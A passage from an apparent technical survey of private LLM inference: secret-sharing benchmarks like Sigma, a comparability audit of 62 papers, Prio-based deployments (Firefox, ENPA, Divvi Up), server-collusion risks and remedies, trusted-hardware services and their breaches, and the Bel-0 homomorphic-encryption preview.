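| Quantity | One pass | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 37.59 s | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Traffic between the servers | 18.9 GB | 3.8 TB |
| Keys for each server | 419 GB | 84 TB |
| Delivering the keys at 9.4 gigabits per second | 357 s | 19.8 hours |

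A KV cache would reduce this considerably, because each step after the first would process only one new token. Neither paper reports a run with a cache, but Ma and colleagues' tests of Sigma on short inputs allow a rough estimate. LLaMA-7B took 6.05 seconds for 16 tokens, 7.65 for 32 and 10.92 for 64, or about 0.1 seconds for each additional token. Extrapolating to a single token gives about 4.5 seconds. At that rate, 200 tokens would take about 15 minutes, plus time to compare each new token with the stored ones.

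The size of the keys follows a similar linear trend, from 72 gigabytes for 16 tokens to 146 gigabytes for 64, which suggests nearly 50 gigabytes for one token. So a cache removes most of the work that depends on the length of the text but leaves a large fixed part. That part is roughly the size of a mask for every weight. If it does contain those masks, the servers could in principle keep much of it from one token to the next.

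### An audit of 62 systems

Das and colleagues examined whether published results like these can be compared at all. They collected 62 papers on private transformer inference from 2022 to July 2026 and filled in a standard card for each, recording its largest model, its security assumptions, its changes to the model and what its timings included. They then checked every possible pair of papers, 1,891 in all, against eight conditions:

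- The systems protect the same things.
- They make the same assumptions about who takes part and how those parties might misbehave.
- They run the same kind of model and task.
- They preserve the original model to the same degree.
- Their timings cover the same stages of the work.
- They treat batches of queries in the same way.
- They use similar networks.
- Both papers report enough detail to check.

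Only one pair of papers, Euston and NEXUS, met all eight criteria. The kind of model and task matched in 395 pairs. Requiring the same faithfulness to the original model reduced these to 277, and matching the security assumptions, the protected data and the scope of the timings left 58. Most of the remaining pairs were excluded because a paper omitted some detail. Euston and NEXUS are both based on homomorphic encryption, and they met all the criteria because one team reimplemented the other's system. The two papers still differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation.

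Das and colleagues filled in the cards by hand, then had a language model extract the same fields from the papers without seeing their entries. The two sets matched on 70% of entries overall, and on 87 to 98% for the type of cryptography, the protected data and the assumed adversary. Das and colleagues then checked the disagreements and corrected 40 of 992 entries. Counting every missing detail as a match would raise the number of comparable pairs from 1 to 93, still only 5% of all pairs.

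The result is a strong reason not to rank systems by the speeds in their abstracts. However, the audit can miss fair tests. Ma and colleagues ran Sigma and FuseFSS on the same hardware, but the audit does not count that pair as comparable because it uses what each paper reports about its own system.

Security is much more consistent across the corpus than measurement. Fifty-five of the systems assume semi-honest parties, and 49 protect both the input and the model, at least from the other party. Das and colleagues also tried to identify the causes of each reported speedup. Better cryptography contributed in 49 papers, but it was never the only change. Other changes included simpler models, faster hardware and a narrower definition of the reported time.

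### The 13-billion-weight plateau

The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when the Sigma paper appeared. The maximum then stayed at 13 billion, while openly documented models passed one trillion. Das and colleagues exclude two larger results from this series. CryptoMoE ran a model with 16.4 billion weights, of which only about 2.8 billion are active for any one token. FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model.

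To estimate what larger models would need, they fitted a curve to each system's published measurements. For Sigma, the key size grows roughly as the number of weights raised to the power 0.72. Going from 13 to 70 billion weights, a 5.4-fold increase, would therefore multiply the key size by about 3.4, from 419 gigabytes to 1.4 terabytes.

| System and quantity | Published | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
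|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, time per pass without preprocessing | 38 s (13 billion) | 115 s | 384 s |
| Sigma, traffic per pass | 19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| Sigma, keys per pass | 419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA, three servers, time per token | 164 s (7 billion) | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee, time per token | 832 s (7 billion) | 2.3 h | 13 h |

The Sigma curve, when fitted to only the three smaller models, predicted the 13-billion-weight results to within 8%. But a 405-billion-weight model is 31 times larger than any in the data, and the curve does not account for a server running out of memory.

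The Sigma projections may well be too low. The work for matrix products grows in proportion to the number of weights, and these products make up more of the total in larger models. Scaling all of Sigma's 13-billion-weight results in the same proportion gives 202 seconds and 2.3 terabytes of keys at 70 billion weights, and about 20 minutes and 13 terabytes at 405 billion. The BumbleBee row may be too high, because it starts from 832 seconds (13.9 minutes), about 1.7 times the 7.96 minutes that Lu and colleagues report in their main test.

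Das and colleagues conclude that private inference at 70 billion weights takes a thousand to a hundred thousand times as long as ordinary inference. This slowdown is much larger than Gupta and colleagues' factor of 73, mainly because the two comparisons use different baselines. Gupta and colleagues compare a full pass over 128 tokens with the same pass in PyTorch, while Das and colleagues compare each pass with the tens of milliseconds that an ordinary service needs to produce one more token. The second comparison is closer to what a chat user would notice, although it includes the extra time Sigma takes because it has no cache.

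### Larger models since July 2026

Newer systems have run larger models, but with different protections. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, September 2026) reports running Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, with the prompt hidden from the machine that does most of the computation. A trusted machine masks each list of activations and sends it to an untrusted server, which multiplies it by a public weight matrix. The trusted machine then removes the mask and computes the non-linear functions in plaintext. It spends only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

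The trusted machine can be the user's own, but every matrix product needs a round of messages, so the method works well only over a very short link. Merbaum and colleagues tested it with graphics processors in one data centre, where the trusted processor might run inside a trusted execution environment. A cloud customer would then depend on that hardware to hide the prompt. The researchers also ran Llama 4, with 400 billion weights, but in a mode that only checks the server's work and lets the server see the prompt.

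MOSAIC, a system from about the same time, is designed for the same setting as Maverick and also hides the weights from the untrusted processors. Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC on the 72-billion-weight model, though MOSAIC's time includes preparing its masks and Maverick's does not. Both results show that masking can be fast at this scale when one trusted machine handles the non-linear steps, and two-server secret sharing is slower largely because it has no such machine.

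Another system, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (September 2026), uses homomorphic encryption on a single server to hide the prompt, but the server holds the weights in plaintext. A review, *From Models to Services* (November 2026), found that most cryptographic evaluations still stop at models the size of BERT. Llama2-13B therefore appears to remain the largest model anyone has run under Sigma's kind of protection, which masks both the prompt and the weights throughout.

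### From a local link to a real service

A test on a fast local link measures computing time, traffic and key size well, because these do not depend on distance. It is a poor guide to waiting time, because a delay of 0.05 milliseconds adds almost no time to each round. Two independent operators will usually have their servers in separate buildings, perhaps in different cities, so the delay between them will usually be longer.

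Gupta and colleagues also tested Sigma at 305 megabits per second with a delay of 60 milliseconds.

| Model | Local link | Slower, longer link | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.09 s | 7 s | 80× |
| GPT-2 | 1.51 s | 53 s | 35× |
| Llama2-7B | 23.09 s | 5.7 min | 15× |
| Llama2-13B | 37.59 s | 8.3 min | 13× |

BERT-tiny exchanges 0.02 gigabytes, which takes about half a second at 305 megabits per second. Nearly all of its 7 seconds must therefore be waiting, or roughly 110 delays of 60 milliseconds, about 55 for each of its two blocks. If each of Llama2-13B's 40 blocks needs a similar number, the servers wait about 2,200 times. That adds more than two minutes at 60 milliseconds per delay but only about two seconds at 1 millisecond, so two operators in the same city with a fast link could come close to the local results. These tests again leave out the keys, which would take three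 hours to reach each server at 305 megabits per second.

Long prompts are harder to handle because time and traffic grow faster than prompt length. With Sigma, an eightfold increase in GPT-2's prompt, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, raised the time from 1.5 to 21.4 seconds and the traffic from 0.8 to 16 gigabytes. The last doubling multiplied the time by 2.8 and the traffic by 3. If the next three doublings did the same, an 8,192-token prompt would take about 8 minutes and 430 gigabytes, for a model with only 124 million weights. These estimates are probably low, because each factor should keep rising towards 4 as attention accounts for more of the work.

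With one user, the dealer can deliver the keys overnight, and the user notices only the 38 seconds. A busy service needs new keys as fast as it answers, so key delivery can limit how many answers it gives. At 38 seconds per pass, one pair of servers could make about 2,300 passes a day through Llama2-13B, using nearly a petabyte of keys on each server. At 9.4 gigabits per second, the dealer can deliver enough keys for only 242 passes. Without a cache, that is enough for one 200-token answer a day, with a few passes left over. At that delivery rate, servers running at the published speeds, which exclude preprocessing, would be idle most of the day. Adding more links or generating keys next to the servers would help.

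Processing queries together can make a system look faster without shortening any individual user's wait. NEXUS, one of the two comparable systems in the audit, takes 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 queries at once. Das and colleagues estimate that a single query would take about 28 minutes.

These benchmarks fit mixture-of-experts models least well. Both servers must store shares of every expert, so a model with one trillion weights needs about 77 times as much storage as one with 13 billion. The gap in computing time could be much smaller if hiding the choice of experts adds little work, or larger if the servers have to run every expert. The published timings for Sigma and FuseFSS cover only dense models, in which every token uses all the weights, so they can't show which is closer to the truth.

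## Deployed systems and the non-collusion assumption

Two-server secret sharing has run on millions of phones and browsers to add up numbers from many people. These deployments show who agrees to run the second server and what keeps the two operators from colluding.

Nearly all of them use Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford University introduced in 2017. Suppose a software maker wants to know how many users have a certain feature switched on, without learning any one user's setting. Each device writes 1 for on and 0 for off, splits that number into two shares and sends one to each server. With three users and the 8-bit ring, the servers might hold these numbers:

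| User's value | First server's share | Second server's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 57 |
| 0 | 90 | 166 |
| 1 | 31 | 226 |
| Total, modulo 256 | 65 | 193 |

The servers reveal only their totals, 65 and 193. These add up to 258, which wraps to 2, so the software maker learns that two users have the feature on.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early user of Prio. Its *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) reports a six-week trial in Nightly, Firefox's test version. The trial gathered more than 3 million values, all of a harmless kind that Firefox already collected. After the engineers fixed a small fault, Prio's totals exactly matched those from the ordinary collection. Mozilla later recorded the pilot as complete and stopped sending the pilot's data.

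The second trial involved more sensitive information. Firefox blocks known trackers using a list of rules, and Mozilla wanted to count the sites on which each rule took effect. Collecting these data directly could reveal which sites a person visits. Mozilla's *Next steps in privacy-preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2019) announced a test with 1% of Nightly users.

Mozilla ran both servers in both trials, so the users had to trust Mozilla just as they would have without Prio. The company was open about this and promised to find an independent operator before using the system more widely. A developer explained in *Enable Origin Telemetry*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker, that the feature would stay in Nightly until then.

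Five years after the first trial, Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) named the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) as a partner. ISRG is the US non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. During those five years, engineers from several organisations also drafted DAP, the common standard for such systems. Pitman's *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (2023) says that ISRG runs one server, while Mozilla runs the other and combines the totals.

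Mozilla names ISRG's reputation as the safeguard. ISRG has staked that reputation on running the service faithfully, so it would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat. This argument is reasonable for an organisation that depends on public trust, but it would be weaker for a little-known hosting company.

The system still appears to be in use. In early 2026, Mozilla's *Data Collection*, part of Firefox's documentation, listed it as an approved way to gather sensitive statistics, with ISRG operating a server. Searchfox, an index of Firefox's source code, still showed the reporting software that May. Mozilla also built a related experiment in measuring advertisements into Firefox 128, but never activated it and later removed it, according to the company's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*.

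### Exposure-notification analytics

The largest of these deployments, Exposure Notifications Private Analytics (ENPA), was created during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google had built a system that warned phone users who had been near an infected person, but health authorities could learn almost nothing from it about how well it worked. ENPA gave them totals, such as how many phones had shown a warning and how long after the exposure.

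Five organisations ran the US version, and a sixth paid for part of it.

| Task | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Checking that reports come from real phones, and forwarding the encrypted shares | Apple and Google |
| Adding the first set of shares | ISRG, with money from the Linux Foundation for Public Health |
| Adding the second set of shares | The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency |
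| Combining the two totals for the health authorities | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation |

ISRG had processed two billion values when ENPA covered eleven US states and Washington, D.C. By 2023, the total had reached 61.9 billion data points, according to the MITRE slides *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* (Hankus, 2023). Sixteen US jurisdictions and five elsewhere had joined. Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023 (Wehealth, *Exposure Notifications*), which left ENPA without its source of data.

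Users had to opt in, and each health authority signed a data use agreement with MITRE that covered the finished totals, not the shares. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) requires independent parties to run the two servers that add the shares, and assumes that they will not collude. The white paper describes no mechanism for detecting collusion.

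If the two servers had colluded, they could have read individual reports almost intact. Each phone added random noise before splitting its answers into shares, but it flipped each yes or no with a probability of only 1/(e⁸ + 1), or about once in 2,982 answers. Apple and Google also give a much stronger privacy guarantee, with ε below 0.84 for 100,000 phones (and δ at one in 100,000), but it applies only to the totals.

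ENPA had another protection that a language-model service would lack. Apple and Google removed network addresses and exact upload times before forwarding the shares, so two colluding operators would have had reports without names. In a language-model service, the prompt often identifies its writer, and the servers have to return the answer to the user.

### Divvi Up

ISRG turned its part of ENPA into a general service, which it renamed Divvi Up after processing more than 12 billion values by its own count. An application's developer chooses what to measure. ISRG runs one of the two servers, and the developer's organisation or another provider runs the other (ISRG, *About Divvi Up*).

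Its scale outside public health is harder to judge. ISRG's *Divvi Up* lists three users: Firefox, Horizontal (which makes software for human-rights work), and Tinfoil (a website-analytics service that uses a modified copy of the software). Researchers have also built a prototype that combines model updates from many devices. ISRG offers paid pilots and still listed Divvi Up among its projects in November 2026.

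### Why adding up is easier than running a model

The servers in these systems can add shares without exchanging messages, so they communicate only to catch cheating users. A user could otherwise distort the total by submitting 1,000 instead of 1.

ENPA catches this with the equation x·(x − 1) = 0, which holds only if x is 0 or 1. Testing it involves multiplying two hidden numbers, which would normally use up Beaver triples. But the phone knows x, so it can do the multiplication itself and attach a proof that it did so correctly. To check the proof for a whole report, each server computes three numbers from its own part and sends them to the other, however many answers the report contains.

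A language-model user can't help the servers in this way. Most of the multiplications involve weights that the user must not see, and the user chose a remote service to avoid doing the computation. The servers therefore have to perform every multiplication themselves, with fresh random material each time.

ENPA handled far less data than private language-model inference requires. Its shares are 4-byte numbers. If each of the 61.9 billion data points in ENPA's entire history were one such number, the shares would take up 248 gigabytes on each server. Sigma needs 419 gigabytes of keys on each server for one pass through Llama2-13B. Even at ten numbers per data point, ENPA's shares would take up only as much space as the keys for about six passes.

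ENPA could also tolerate long delays. Its servers left signed messages for each other in cloud storage and could produce their totals once a day. Running a language model on two servers takes thousands of exchanges for each token, and each must finish before the next can start. The success of these deployed systems is good evidence that organisations can run two-server cryptography reliably, but little evidence about whether they could run a language model that way.

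### How two operators can become one

What two colluding servers learn is simple: everything. Several ordinary business arrangements could lead to that result without anyone setting out to cheat.

Payment is the most obvious source of pressure on operators to collude. In ENPA, a foundation paid for ISRG's server and the National Cancer Institute ran its own, so neither operator depended on the other for money. With Divvi Up, a customer can run one server and pay ISRG to run the other. An operator that relies on such fees has less reason to refuse an improper request. A language-model service could be worse, because the model owner would probably collect the revenue and pay both operators. The owner would want them to keep its weights secret, but it might want the prompts. The user would have no contract with either operator.

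Hosting both servers on the same cloud is a subtler problem. In *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (2022), ISRG engineer Geoghegan explains that the two servers that added up the shares ran on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the shares. This took considerable extra work. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times to read a file on Google's, and Geoghegan warns that a mistake in any of the accounts or permissions involved could leave a security hole.

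When running the language model Llama2-13B, Sigma took 13 times as long over a slow, distant link as over a fast local one. Operators who want acceptable speed will therefore be tempted to put their servers in the same building, where they may share a landlord, technicians and network equipment.

Staff can also bring the shares together. ENPA was hard to test because a corrupted share looks just like a valid one. A full test also needed software from at least three organisations. Letting one engineer see both shares would be the easiest way to find a fault, but the system must prevent this.

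Although ENPA's two adding servers ran in separate clouds, they apparently used the same software, written by ISRG. Phones also relied on a single certificate authority, controlled by Apple, to authenticate both servers' encryption keys. A serious compromise of the software or the certificate authority could have undone the separation between the servers.

Shared software matters most in a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that both operators suffer one in the same year is 0.25%. If a fifth of each operator's risk comes from flaws that hit both at once, the chance rises to about 1.2%. Shared flaws are common in practice. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that two competing inference companies, Phala and NEAR AI, both build on a package called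 dstack. A customer who hired Phala to run one server and NEAR AI to run the other would have two operators with a common weak point.

A court could also order both operators to hand over their shares. ENPA would have given little protection against a US order, since ISRG is a US organisation, the National Cancer Institute belongs to the US government, and both clouds are American. Moving a server abroad would not be enough, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers that receive a valid order to produce data they control even if they store it in another country. Operators who delete each prompt's shares after answering would have no old prompts to produce, but they would still have the weights, and an order might require them to keep future shares.

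Users would probably never find out that the two operators had colluded, because the operators can copy their shares to a third machine without changing the protocol, and the user still gets the same answer at the same speed. A server that changes its calculations, by contrast, may produce a wrong answer, which someone could notice.

### Making collusion harder or riskier

Designers have proposed legal, organisational and cryptographic remedies, most of which prevent some routes to collusion without detecting any.

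| Measure | What it could detect | What it would deter or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in different jurisdictions | Nothing | One court or one new owner gaining control of both |
| Audits | Shared access, bad settings and unapproved software | Careless or lasting links between operators |
| Refreshed shares | Nothing | Combining stored shares stolen at different times |
| More servers | Nothing | Collusion by a few operators, if every share is needed |
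| Traceable secret sharing | A server that sold its share, if the owner finds the buyer's tool | Selling shares |
| Secret sharing with snitching | Collusion that one of the participants reports | Deals between operators who distrust each other |

Separate jurisdictions help only if the operating companies themselves are in different countries and have no common parent. Courts can still cooperate across borders, but an order would have to satisfy two legal systems. The extra distance between the servers also slows the model down.

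Audits can confirm who owns each operator, who holds the passwords and what software is running, but not that nobody copied a file last month. Even flaws in public code are hard to find. Miller describes how a company called teemoon reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had published since July 2026. By September it had noted that some administrative functions required no password and that only one program shielded them from outside requests, but it missed the two flaws that an attacker used in November to get past that program and run malicious code.

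Adding servers gives only limited protection against collusion. In many three-server systems, including PUMA, each server holds two of the three shares to make multiplication more efficient. Any two servers can then recover the secret, so three pairs could collude instead of one. Plain additive sharing among three servers requires all three to collude, but each opened value then takes six messages instead of two if each server sends directly to the others. A dealer would still need to collude with only one server, and each added server gives it another to choose from.

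Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan proposed traceable secret sharing in 2021 to address the risk that a buyer offers servers money for their shares and promises that nobody will find out. With ordinary shares, the owner of the secret may be unable to prove who sold them, because the owner created both shares and could have leaked them too. If the owner obtains the buyer's reconstruction software, a traceable scheme lets the owner identify at least one seller, with evidence that the owner could not have fabricated against an honest server. The scheme doesn't help if the operators read the prompts themselves and keep the software private.

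In 2024, Stefan Dziembowski and co-authors proposed secret sharing with snitching, in which illegally reconstructing the secret gives at least one participant proof that it happened. That participant can have the others fined by submitting the proof to a judge, such as a blockchain program that holds a deposit from each server. An operator that colludes therefore risks being reported by its partner. This deterrent is much weaker if one company secretly controls both servers, because it would have no reason to report itself.

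Both schemes protect stored secrets and could in principle protect a model's weights while they are not in use. During inference, the servers need shares they can add and multiply very quickly, and ordinary additive shares contain nothing that would expose a seller or produce a proof.

### What AI companies use instead

AI companies that sell private inference have mostly chosen trusted execution environments. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine running the model can read it. The hardware signs an attestation, a certificate that identifies the code it is running, and the user's software can check this before sending anything.

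The main attraction of protected hardware is speed. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured just under 1% added delay on an Nvidia H100 in its protected mode, running a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. On a smaller model, Sigma took roughly 60 to 70 times as long as unprotected software, not counting the time to deliver its keys.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering this protection on 16 September 2026 in Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation of its models. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the protected version combines protected Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia graphics processors and costs no more than the standard version. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data, and it plans to publish the software so outsiders can check this.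 Customers receive an attestation report with every answer, but Kerner found it unclear whether full verification happens each time or only when the machine starts.

The browser company Brave offers similar protection for one model in its assistant, according to *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (K, 2026). The largest AI companies are at an earlier stage. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and Miller points to earlier white papers on the subject from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote its paper with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025, and it considers how the hardware could protect model weights as well as users' data.

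Recent incidents show how this protection can fail. The security researcher HD Moore tested for misuse by planting fake secrets in prompts, and found evidence of a leak. OpenRouter, a company that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only on trusted hardware. The breached Phala server was running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the attacker got in through faulty software inside the protected machine, so the hardware worked correctly but was guarding a program that the attacker controlled. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption at Venice, a reseller of such services, that would have let an insider read users' answers. At least four volunteer reviews had missed it.

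Physical attacks are a more basic concern, because a cloud host has the machines in its building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They recovered cryptographic keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, using under $1,000 of equipment, physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The recovered keys included those that Intel machines use to sign attestations, so an unprotected machine could pass as a protected one. The same weakness undermined the checks on Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack. A user therefore still relies on the host to guard its building, even though the host may be the party the user wants to exclude.

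### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a company that grew out of a Belgian cryptography laboratory, released a third kind of service. Bel-0, a research preview, runs Llama 3.1 8B under homomorphic encryption on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it generates about two tokens per second after a wait of up to five seconds. Belfort's more detailed *Current limitations* page gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second.

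De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, also writes that only the user holds the key to read the answer. This isn't true of the public preview, where all users share one secret key and Belfort has published the number from which anyone can generate it. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt from the preview, including Belfort, can therefore decrypt it. The company says so and tells people to submit only test data. It chose a shared key because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of additional keys for every secret key it supports. Testers have run the system with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give each user their own in future releases.

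The preview serves one person at a time. It limits prompts to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513 tokens. It also gives the user no proof that the server ran the right model.

Even so, Bel-0 is fast enough to challenge two-server systems. At 1.7 tokens per second, it would write a 200-token answer in about two minutes. Short-input tests of Sigma suggest it would take about 15 minutes with a model of similar size and a cache, not counting key delivery. Sigma ran on only two graphics processors, however. The difference in data is even greater. A Bel-0 user with a personal key would upload 45 gigabytes once, and a 100-token answer would add about 1.4 megabytes of traffic. Sigma would need nearly 50 gigabytes of keys on each server for every token.

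However, Bel-0 has an easier task because it doesn't have to hide Llama's weights, which are public. Its secrecy also presumably depends on the kind of lattice problem for which Anthropic published a quantum algorithm on the same day.

### Whom each approach asks people to trust

| Approach | What the user relies on | What the model owner relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer | No two of the three organisations pooling what they hold | The same |
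| Trusted hardware | The chip makers, the code inside, and everyone with physical access | The same, if the weights are also encrypted outside the hardware |
| Homomorphic encryption on one server | The encryption and the user's own device | The host, unless the weights are public |

Homomorphic encryption requires the least of the user, but it doesn't hide the model from the host when the model's owner rents the server. Trusted hardware and secret sharing can hide both the user's input and the model from a host. Breaking trusted hardware requires attacking the hardware or finding a flaw in its software, while two operators can defeat secret sharing by agreeing to collude. However, a single dishonest host with the right equipment may be able to break trusted hardware alone, but would need a partner to break secret sharing.

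*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, contrasts trusted hardware with the mathematical guarantees of encrypted messaging. Two-server sharing falls between the two. Its guarantee is as strong as that of ordinary encryption, but only as long as two organisations keep a promise not to collude, which outsiders can't check. Running each server inside trusted hardware from a different maker would help, since the operators would then have to break both machines before they could pool their shares.

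### Two-server language models on the market

Cohere, Brave, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice rely on trusted hardware, and Belfort relies on homomorphic encryption. None of them splits the prompt and the weights between two independent operators. Such a service may still exist, since two companies could run one for a private customer without announcing it.

The privacy company Nillion has published a design that comes fairly close. *Fission* (Ugurbil, Mouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a group of servers computes the matrix products on shares. The servers then shuffle the results and reveal parts of them to a separate group of machines, which compute the non-linear functions in plaintext. Fission ran 3 to 8 times faster than CrypTen on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, with inputs of 256 tokens.

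Ugurbil and colleagues present benchmarks and open code, but no service with customers. Their protocol also gets its speed from revealing shuffled activations, which has let attackers recover prompts and weights in other systems. Dividing the activations among several machines should make such attacks harder, but it adds another group of operators who must not pool what they see.
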